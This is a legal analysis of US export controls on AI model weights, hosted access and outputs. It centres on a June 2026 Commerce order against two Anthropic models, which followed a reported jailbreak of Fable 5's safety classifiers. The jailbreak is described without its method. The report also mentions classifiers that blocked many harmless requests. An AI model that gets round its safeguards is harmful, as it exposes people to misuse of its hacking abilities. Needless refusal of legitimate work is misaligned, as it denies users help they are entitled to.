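# Legal standards for export controls on access to AI models and their weights

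## What export control law regulates

Export control law lets a government require a license before certain goods, software or knowledge leave its territory or reach foreigners. It usually covers weapons, the materials and machines for making them, and civilian products that an army could also use. In artificial intelligence, governments have mostly applied it to chips. But in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to deny foreign nationals access to two of its newest models. Commerce lifted the restrictions by the end of the month (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

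Anyone who has to impose, respond to or review an order like that must work out when a government may stop a company from giving foreigners a model or access to one, and what the government must show and say when it does.

In the United States, the scope of export control law comes mostly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the Commerce Department's main authority over "dual-use" exports, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implements the statute through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it also enforces.

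In the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2020), Congress defined a dual-use item as one that has civilian applications as well as military, terrorism, weapons-of-mass-destruction or law-enforcement-related ones. A model that is good at finding software flaws is an obvious candidate, since defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. In *Part 772*, however, BIS treats "dual use" as an informal description and notes that the EAR also cover purely commercial items. An official therefore does not have to prove a military use to bring a product within the rules, though that proof matters later if the official wants to require a license.

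The statute also includes a statement of policy, under which the government is to use export controls only after full consideration of the effect on the US economy, and only to the extent necessary to keep other countries from gaining military potential that would harm US national security, to further US foreign policy significantly, or to meet international obligations. The U.S. Code also lists more specific purposes. The one closest to current worries about AI and hacking is controlling items for use in deliberate disruption of critical infrastructure. Congress also wanted the system to be transparent, predictable and timely, yet flexible enough to meet new threats, but predictability and flexibility conflict whenever an agency has to act quickly on a new technology.

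### From item to penalty

BIS's *Part 736* allows a transaction without a license unless the regulations require one. Whether they do depends on how BIS classifies the item, where it is going, who will use it, what they will use it for, and whether the exporter otherwise supports a weapons project or a military-intelligence user, such as by financing it.

An exporter first considers the item, which may be a commodity, software or "technology", meaning information necessary for developing, producing or using something (or for a few related tasks such as repair). BIS's *Part 734* applies the EAR to items in the United States and to US-origin items anywhere. It also covers some foreign-made items, either because they contain more than a set share of controlled US content (10 or 25 percent by value in most cases, depending on the destination) or because they were made with specified US technology.

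The main exclusion from the EAR is for published software and technology, which the public can already get "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", apart from some encryption software and files for making firearms. Read literally, this exclusion takes a model out of BIS's jurisdiction if its developer posts it for anyone to download and pass on, but not if the developer keeps it on its own servers.

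The term "subject to the EAR" refers only to jurisdiction, and BIS warns readers not to confuse it with a license requirement. Many items subject to the EAR are not on any control list, and BIS labels these EAR99.

Next comes the transaction. Suppose that a developer in California holds the weights of a model, the numbers that the model learned in training, and suppose that BIS has made those weights a controlled item. There are four ways in which the developer or its partners might need permission:

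- Sending the file to a data center in Germany is an export, a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner".
- Sending it on from Germany to Singapore is a reexport.
- Handing it from one German company to another, or putting it to a new use in Germany, is an in-country transfer.
- Opening it to an Indian engineer who works in the California office on a temporary visa is probably a deemed export to India, although the file has not moved.

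A deemed export is a release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. BIS treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. "Release" covers inspections that reveal the technology or source code to a foreign person, and spoken or written exchanges of it. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software.

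Congress and BIS define "foreign person" in nearly the same words. A foreign person is any individual who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a "protected individual" under immigration law, a group that includes refugees and people with asylum. The term also covers foreign governments, international organizations, and companies and other bodies that are neither incorporated in the United States nor organized to do business there. BIS uses "foreign national" as a synonym, so an order about foreign nationals can apply to a foreign company as well as a foreign citizen.

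The deemed-export rule assumes that visitors may take home the knowledge they receive. Citizens and permanent residents fall outside the definition of "foreign person" because the rule treats the United States as their home, so a release to them inside the country sends nothing abroad. Sending the item itself across the border is an export whatever the recipient's nationality, even if that means emailing controlled weights to an American in Paris. For some rules, BIS counts anyone physically in the United States as a "U.S. person". The Indian engineer in California is therefore a foreign person when receiving technology and a U.S. person when deciding whether to help a foreign weapons program.

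After identifying the item and the transaction, the exporter looks for a reason for control. BIS publishes a Commerce Control List, in which each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a technical description and one or more reasons for control, such as national security, regional stability, missile technology or anti-terrorism. The exporter then looks up the reason on a Country Chart, which shows whether it requires a license for the destination country, so the same machine may need a license for one country but not another.

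This is a list-based control, and its great advantage is that an exporter can read it in advance. An end-use control requires a license because of who will use the item or what they will do with it, and it can apply to unlisted items.

A rule on advanced AI chips that BIS put into effect on November 19, 2026 contains both kinds of license requirement, those based on the chip and its destination and those based on who uses its computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license to send listed chips to Thailand, among other countries, unless the recipient qualifies as US-headquartered. The rule also requires a license for chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, in other countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau, so the exporter has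 to find out who the data center's customers are.

End-use controls depend on knowledge, which BIS defines broadly to include awareness that something is highly probable. BIS will infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards facts or avoids learning them. BIS can also tell a company directly that a transaction needs a license by sending it an is-informed letter, which takes effect without a public rule. Just Security describes these letters as a fairly regular tool for stopping sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and often a precursor to broader public restrictions. The June 2026 order was an is-informed letter to one company, but it covered every foreign national in the world.

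An exporter that needs a license can apply to BIS for one, which is a specific authorization for the export or other activity. If BIS intends to refuse, it sends the applicant a letter giving its reason, and the applicant has 45 days to change BIS's mind. The exporter may instead qualify for a License Exception, a standing permission for anyone who meets its published conditions. Exporters can use the ordinary exceptions for list-based requirements, but a company facing an end-use control can use only the few that BIS has written into that particular rule, so it usually has to apply for a license.

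The penalties are heavy enough that few companies will test a doubtful requirement by ignoring it. BIS's *Penalties* page gives a criminal maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. The civil maximum is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still listed the $374,474 figure in August 2026. It is doubtful that each foreign customer's use of a model would count as a separate unlicensed export, but if it did, a popular service could build up an enormous liability within hours.

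BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which bars the company from any transaction subject to the EAR and bars others from taking part in such transactions with it. To prevent an imminent violation, BIS can issue a temporary denial without first hearing from the company, in most cases for up to 180 days at a time.

Separate rules cover arms and sanctions. The State Department controls military items under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) restricts dealings with sanctioned countries and persons.

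### Weights, hosted access and outputs

The steps above depend on knowing what the item is. For an AI model, it could be at least three things, which Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*: the model's weights, access to the running model, and the model's outputs. A restriction on one can leave the other two unrestricted.

Model weights fit export law best because they are a file. Anyone who has the file, the model's architecture and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or safeguards, and no later order can retrieve copies already made. BIS gave weights their own list entry, ECCN 4E091, in a Biden administration rule on the worldwide spread of AI technology, then announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. But in August 2026 the published text of the EAR still defined "model weights" by reference to 4E091 and still contained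 a provision on weights produced abroad. An official who wanted to use the entry would first have to establish whether it is in force.

Most people use the leading commercial models through hosted access. They send a request over the internet, and the provider's computers run the model and return a reply, so the weights stay with the provider. Rozenshtein concludes that a control on weights alone would not affect ordinary users of a hosted model. It would restrict the developer's own foreign employees, some of whom may be the people best placed to fix whatever worried the government. A control on access reaches foreign customers, both in the United States and abroad, but it is unsettled whether using a hosted model is an "export".

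Outputs are the text, code and other material that the model returns. Export law does not regulate most of them, because BIS treats information that is not "technology", such as a summary of a novel, as outside the EAR. Detailed instructions for building a controlled weapon component could well be technology. Rozenshtein suggests that the definition arguably covers some outputs, such as those that would help an adversary carry out a cyberattack. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that this theory could not easily support the June letter, which named the two models but no particular outputs.

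A control on outputs would most directly address the harm that officials fear. It is also the hardest to write in advance, because nobody has a list of everything a model might produce. In practice it depends on the provider's filters, so disputes about the control are about how well the filters work.

Hosted access to a model differs from remote access to chips, though the two are easy to confuse, especially since BIS announced a rule on the latter in November 2026. A customer who rents chips brings its own software and may train its own model on them, while a customer of a hosted model gets answers from somebody else's model. The November rule concerns customers who rent chips. BIS (2026) described it as a response to the remote use of advanced chips and servers through data centers in third countries.

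### The people who apply the law

A BIS official drafting a restriction must first choose which of these objects to control. If foreign users have reportedly found a way around a model's safeguards, for example, a control on the weights would not stop them. A control on all foreign access would, but it would also block a hospital in Toronto and a foreign graduate student in Ohio. The official also needs a legal power that covers the chosen object and evidence of a risk serious enough to justify using that power. Some of that evidence may be secret.

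A company that receives a restriction has to work out, often within hours, what it covers and whether it can comply in part. Export law classifies people by citizenship and immigration status, which online services seldom record. According to Rozenshtein, Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. If drafters don't ask what a company can check, the restriction may be far wider in practice than on paper.

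Customers are in a weaker position. They do not receive the letter, may never see its reasons, and can lose a tool their business depends on. They also carry some legal risk, because BIS forbids anyone to buy or use an item that is subject to the EAR and has been, or is about to be, exported if they know of a violation connected with it.

A judge reviewing the restriction has a narrower task than the official who wrote it. The judge decides whether the agency had the power it used, and may have to do so without seeing all the evidence or without being able to discuss it with the company. A legislator can ask more broadly whether the agency should have that power, and can rewrite the definitions of "export" and "technology" that everyone else has to rely on.

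## The June 2026 order on two Anthropic models

Commerce's order to Anthropic lasted 18 days, from June 12 to June 30, 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed, relaxed and then withdrew it in three letters to the company. Reporters have seen all three, so the main terms of the order are fairly well known. The talks around the letters are harder to reconstruct because most accounts come from one side or from anonymous sources.

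### Before the order

On June 2, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order on AI models with advanced hacking abilities. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a classified process for measuring those abilities. The NSA's director would use the process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The same agencies were to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

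Trump added that nothing in that section authorized "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can derive from that section, and a later clause preserves any authority that a statute already gives an agency, so it does not rule out the government blocking a release. Commerce did not need the executive order to use export control law. Its letter to Anthropic was hard to reconcile with the policy Trump had announced ten days earlier, but it probably did not breach the order's terms.

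Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, shortly after the 60 days began. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like harmful hacking tasks. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones.

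The government knew that the release was coming. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government among several groups that together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch. It is less clear whether officials approved the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that they did, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #2* quotes an Axios report in which a source close to the company makes the weaker claim that Anthropic told the government about the planned date several times and the government did not object.

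Relations between the administration and Anthropic were already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes two earlier disputes. In the first, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but the company wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration responded by telling federal agencies to stop using the models and labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk.

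The second dispute was about an earlier Mythos model, which Anthropic had released to selected partners in April. The administration approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, some officials wanted a restriction before they had heard about a flaw in the new model.

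### June 11 and June 12

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the flaw while testing Fable 5. It was a way around the model's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, and Amazon told Anthropic about it. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak on June 11, during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials referred Jassy to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak, but also expressed concern about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

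At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The White House asked the NSA to help review the problem, and the NSA answered that it believed someone could strip away Fable 5's guardrails, according to unnamed people cited in *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026). Amazon has said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

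The events of June 12 come from several sources (all times are Eastern):

- Early in the day, administration officials spoke with Anthropic for hours and failed to persuade it to withdraw the newest model, an official told Axios.
- At 1 p.m., the government called and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source in the same report.
- At 5:21 p.m., Lutnick's letter arrived, according to Anthropic.
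- By 10 p.m., Anthropic had taken both models offline, according to Herrera and Nolan.

On the Axios timeline, the 90-minute deadline expired almost three hours before the letter came. It would then have applied to an informal demand, made before any license requirement existed, and Anthropic let it pass. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, instead treats the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the letter. But Anthropic describes the order as taking effect immediately, so the letter itself gave the company no time to adjust.

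Lutnick addressed the letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, quotes from a copy. Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, to any destination or to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement also covered deemed exports, including those to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company was to apply through BIS's online portal, and the requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it in another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

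The letter rested on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license because there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the ECRA power, and lawyers dispute whether either power applies. Lutnick also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for noncompliance, Dawn reported.

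Lutnick named the kind of risk that section 744.22 requires but did not give the facts behind it. This reconciles two press reports that seem to conflict. Reuters reported that Lutnick acted because he feared that foreign military intelligence would get the models, while Bloomberg reported that his letter gave no basis for the restrictions. Harvard Law Review points out that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic wrote that evening that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. The company could say only that its "understanding" was that the bypass had caused the order. It had reviewed a report that it believed to be the order's basis, and the government had given it only verbal evidence.

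### Why everyone lost access

The letter did not bar Americans from using either model, but they lost access because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because the letter also covered foreign persons inside the United States. Applying for a license would not have helped that night either, since any access by a foreign user before BIS granted one might have counted as a violation.

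Lutnick may have intended the shutdown. According to a reporter's post reproduced on Backlist, Amodei told him on June 12, "This means we can't have the model out," and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." One post is weak evidence, but it fits the administration's public account, in which officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it altogether. Export control law probably would not have let Commerce directly order Anthropic to withdraw the model from American users, but a rule about foreign nationals had the same result.

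### Two accounts of the risk

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, gave the administration's account on X on June 13. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the bypass, and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or pull the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the administration then acted reluctantly. Sacks also rejected suggestions that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that senior White House officials had told Politico the controls were a last resort.

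Other officials, speaking anonymously, were harsher. One told Lawrence that Anthropic's handling of the problem had damaged the government's trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Herrera and Nolan report that officials told Anthropic the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that the government worried these abilities would become available "to people who shouldn't have them". These accounts do not describe what a user could do with the bypass.

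In its June 12 statement, Anthropic wrote that the demonstration it had reviewed found a small number of minor software vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. No tester had found a "universal" bypass, which would unlock a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic expected that someone eventually would, because it thinks no developer can yet make a model completely resistant.

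Anthropic's June 30 account was slightly less favorable to the company. It added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. When Anthropic then tested other models on the same material, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, which its classifiers had been blocking out of caution.

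More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, sided with Anthropic in an open letter on June 14. There were also reports that a Chinese group had gained access to one of Anthropic's models, which would be closer to the risk Lutnick named. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with the company, according to Fortune.

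Both sides accept that the bypass worked and that Anthropic did not withdraw Fable 5 when officials first asked. They disagree about how serious the bypass was and whether Anthropic refused to fix it.

Anthropic has the better public evidence on how serious the issue was, because it named the models it compared and said what they could do. But its comparison covers only the results in Amazon's report. Those results could be harmless even if the same method, used on harder targets, would have drawn out abilities that weaker models lack. The NSA's reported view, that someone could strip away the guardrails, goes beyond those results. Anthropic denies this, and the unnamed people who relayed the NSA's view did not give the agency's evidence.

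The disagreement over the alleged refusal may be mostly about wording. Amodei argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow, and an official who wanted the model taken down could reasonably have taken that as a refusal. The 90-minute ultimatum to fix or withdraw the model was in practice a demand to withdraw it, since Anthropic announced its fix 18 days later.

It is unclear what fix would have satisfied the government at that point. Some press accounts said officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think is impossible. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that if perfect guardrails were impossible, the solution might be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". This suggests that the government's loss of confidence in the company may have mattered about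 as much as the flaw itself.

### The letters of June 26 and June 30

Anthropic's senior technical staff met Commerce officials and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross on June 15. By the next day the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Co-founder Tom Brown then met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei took a hands-off role to reduce friction, according to people cited in a Bloomberg report in Fortune. Meanwhile, a customer with employees in Canada sued the government over the order.

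Lutnick sent the second letter to Brown on June 26. He cited "significant progress" in the talks and wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to the organizations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Semafor reported that the annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies.

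The exemption depended on where a person worked and no longer on citizenship. That made it much easier to apply, since a company can usually tell which institution holds an account even when it does not know each user's nationality. Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if officials were mainly worried about unknown users. Lutnick also kept the right to change the license requirements if circumstances changed, and to change the list of approved organizations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

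The third letter, on June 30, withdrew the license requirement for both models. Anthropic had committed to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity, as DW reported from a copy seen by Reuters. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider, and to require a license again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter gives no criteria for doing so and does not promise notice, a hearing or an appeal. It also notes that the terms of the commitments remain undisclosed.

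Lutnick wrote on X that Commerce had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. But the executive order had said it was not creating a process for approval before release. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 went back to the approved US organizations, while Anthropic continued to discuss wider access with the government.

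The technical part of the settlement was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working with the government. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. The figure doesn't measure resistance to other techniques. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, examined both the old safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic reports that they agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, Commerce's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when Commerce issued its order. This does not settle the dispute, because generally strong safeguards can still have one serious flaw, and Anthropic does not say when CAISI reached its view of the old ones.

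Anthropic also went beyond the letter's reported commitments. It promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass. A bypass would score higher the further it takes a user beyond existing tools, the more kinds of attack it works for, the less effort an attack then needs, and the easier the technique is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion. Officials and Anthropic had no such agreed scale in June, which helps explain why they disagreed so sharply about the same report.

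### Questions from Congress

On June 18, while both models were still offline, Reps. Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two Democrats and two Republicans, sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions and asked for answers by June 26 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the factual basis for finding a risk of military-intelligence use and the technical evaluations behind it. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether Commerce had tested them against the same standard. Other questions covered when officials first raised their concerns with the company, what would lead Commerce to lift the requirement, and who would decide. The members also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that ECRA requires for emerging technologies. They offered to hear the answers in a classified session if necessary.

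According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, testified at a July budget hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but they do not have to approve is-informed letters.

Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the order, which he said rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, Kessler pointed to CAISI as the part of Commerce that makes such assessments. Less than two days passed between Jassy's call and the letter, which left little time for a new evaluation. Kessler's answer is more plausible if officials were drawing on months of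 concern about Mythos, as the reports about the NSA suggest. But he did not say what CAISI had found or when.

Members of both parties were uneasy about the method. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of funding more enforcement. Kessler expected more rules on the release of frontier models, but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

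Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked what would make the next developer come forward under a framework that was supposed to be voluntary. Kessler replied that developers now know that BIS can restrict the spread of their models if they do not follow the path in the executive order. OpenAI had already limited a release at the government's request, without a letter. On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, it released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners and called the arrangement a short-term step. Spencer Fane argues that the threat of another order makes the voluntary framework coercive in practice, and Kessler's answer supports that reading.

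By September, Secretary Lutnick was describing the outcome as cooperation. "We trust Anthropic," he said in an interview for Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). "They've done what we asked."

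## Deciding whether weights, access or outputs count as an export

Lutnick's letter required a license for any export of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, but neither model left Anthropic's servers when a customer used it. The requirement could be valid only if the models or their outputs were items subject to the EAR, and if giving foreigners access counted as exporting or releasing those items. Without both conditions, BIS could not require a license, even if the models were dangerous.

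Most of the argument is about a few words in the EAR's definitions. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (Part 734) defines an export in section 734.13 as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". The deemed export rule covers "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code "but not object code". Under section 734.15, an inspection is a release only if it "reveals" technology or source code, though "oral or written exchanges" of either also count. Section 772.1, as quoted in *Technology Definitions*, a page from DTSA, a Pentagon agency that works on export licensing, limits technology to "information necessary for" listed activities such as development or operation. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology and software "made available to the public" without limits on passing it on.

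Note 1 to the definition of "technology" lists "models" among the forms technology can take. This doesn't help the government much, because the word dates back to at least 1996, according to Mayer Brown, and the drafters can't have had today's AI models in mind.

BIS also notes that Part 734 defines how much of its statutory power it has exercised, not the full scope of that power. BIS could therefore try to widen the definitions in Part 734. But Congress defined "export" in ECRA in nearly the same words as Part 734 does, so BIS may have little room to widen them.

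### Weights

Weights are the easiest of the three to classify as an export, and even critics of the June order mostly accept that export control law can cover them. Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit. Harvard Law Review doubts that hosted access is an export but accepts that giving someone access to the weights themselves probably releases technology.

It is less clear whether weights are software or technology. The EAR treat software as a collection of programs, meaning instructions that a computer carries out, which describes the code that runs a model. The weights are numbers that the code reads, so they look more like technology, which includes information necessary for operating the model. BIS took this view in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which created entry 4E091 for the weights of certain advanced closed models. The E marks technology, while software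 entries have a D. The rule of November 19, 2026 removed that entry, according to Morrison Foerster. The removal ends the doubt about whether the entry was in force but leaves weights without an official classification.

Whether weights count as technology or software matters most for foreign staff in the United States. Showing weights to an Indian engineer in California is a deemed export to India if the weights are technology, but it may not be if they are machine-readable software, because the deemed-export rule excludes object code. A company could argue that weights resemble object code, since no person can read them and a computer produces them automatically. But developers adapt a model by changing its weights directly, as programmers do with source code. Treating weights as technology is probably the better reading. The classification hardly matters for a shipment abroad, since section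 734.13(a)(1) covers items of every kind.

An engineer who can copy the file can run or retrain the model, even if looking at its billions of numbers teaches the engineer nothing and so "reveals" no technology. The words "otherwise transferring" would cover this kind of access. BIS kept those words over a commenter's objection in its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), explaining that releases are only one kind of transfer.

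Under the 2016 rule, an engineer who has permission to open the weights but never does so has not received a release, because BIS does not count "theoretical or potential access" as a release. If a hacker steals the weights, the hacker causes the release, and the developer is not responsible unless it conspired with the hacker or knew what would happen. The rule treats a developer that shares a password, knowing that the recipient will use it for an unlicensed release, the same as one that hands over the technology.

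Under another exception, section 734.18(a)(5), sending or storing unclassified technology or software is not an export if the owner encrypts it end to end to a federal standard or an equally good one, gives no third party the means to decrypt it, and does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo. A developer can therefore keep an encrypted backup of its weights in Germany without exporting them. Running the model there is different because someone must first decrypt the weights. Section 734.15(b) requires permission for an act that releases technology or software, to oneself or another person, if exporting it to that person would need permission.

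#### Open weights

Publishing weights normally takes them outside the EAR. Section 734.7 lists posting on public websites as an example of publication and does not require a developer to get permission first. When BIS revised the definition of "published" in 2016, one commenter called internet posting a "loophole", another warned of intentional abuse, and a third observed that publishing controlled technology would apparently free it from control. BIS confirmed that published technology and software are not subject to the EAR. The odd result is that a developer who may not send a file to one foreign laboratory can apparently make it available to all of them by posting it publicly. Developers can still reasonably rely on BIS's decision.

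A university group that trains a model to publish it may be outside the rules even before publication. The EAR exclude technology and software that come out of fundamental research, which BIS defines as research whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have not accepted proprietary or national security restrictions. The exclusion doesn't cover controlled technology that a company lends to the researchers for their work.

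Some releases that developers call "open" may not meet the definition of "published". BIS does not count copyright as a restriction on dissemination, so an ordinary open-source license does not stop weights from counting as published. A developer that forbids users to pass the weights on, or lets only approved applicants download them, probably has not published them. It is less clear whether leaked weights count as published. A commenter pointed out in 2016 that the definition did not address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed, and added only that other laws address such cases.

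Harvard Law Review suggests that the exclusion for published software gives Anthropic a "plausible out" for Fable 5 as well. Section 734.7 offers some support for this, because its examples include subscriptions open to anyone who wants to buy the published information. But Anthropic's subscribers bought the use of a model whose weights remained secret, so it is hard to see how the software itself was published.

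### Hosted access

BIS has considered arrangements similar to a hosted model in three advisory opinions, which are letters answering questions from companies.

In the earliest advisory opinion on cloud computing, BIS (2009) considered providers that let customers run programs on the provider's computers over the internet. It concluded that selling computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". For the same reason, the provider did not have to ask customers their nationality. But a provider does export something if it sends the customer controlled software or unpublished manuals, and it may need a license for knowingly helping with missiles or with chemical or biological weapons, even if it exports nothing.

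In the second opinion, issued in January 2011, BIS concluded that a provider does not make a deemed export when a foreign network administrator on its staff sees a customer's controlled technology, because the provider is not the exporter of that technology. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) describes the reasoning of the 2009 opinion as hard to reconcile with ordinary export principles, and finds "no clear victor" in the 2011 opinion either. The 2011 opinion would not help Anthropic with its own foreign engineers, because they work with Anthropic's weights rather than a customer's.

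BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) covers the case closest to a hosted model. The customers used all of a program's features on a US server without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, because the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. It reached the same conclusion for foreign government users of encryption software, even though downloading that software would have raised licensing questions. But BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context", and did not explain what technology it had in mind.

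Mayer Brown reports that companies have relied widely on these opinions, and all three still appear in BIS's public list, *Advisory Opinions*. They are good evidence of how BIS read its own rules for years, but not proof that it must always read them that way. BIS warned in 2009 that any change in the facts could change the answer. The provider in that opinion could not see what its customers were running, whereas an AI provider supplies the program and often monitors its use. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted that the EAR did not directly discuss cloud computing.

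BIS made its position somewhat firmer in 2016, when two commenters on the new definitions asked about services. It answered that the EAR do not control services as such, apart from two provisions on weapons support and known violations. The EAR control exports of commodities, software and technology, whether or not the export is part of a service. An AI provider such as Anthropic could therefore still face a license requirement if its service delivers controlled technology, but the power of the service alone would not create one.

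Harvard Law Review also relies on BIS's statement about potential access. The statement shows that offering a model to foreigners is not enough to count as a release. It is of little help when a person has actually used the model, because whether a release occurred then depends on what their access revealed.

The provider can also argue from how BIS treats object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Giving a foreign person in the United States a complete copy of a program's object code is not a deemed export, so letting the same person use a program without receiving a copy should not be one either. This argument works well for foreign users in the United States, but it doesn't help with users abroad, because sending object code across the border is an ordinary export. For users abroad, the provider has to argue that it sent no part of the program.

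#### Distillation and software keys

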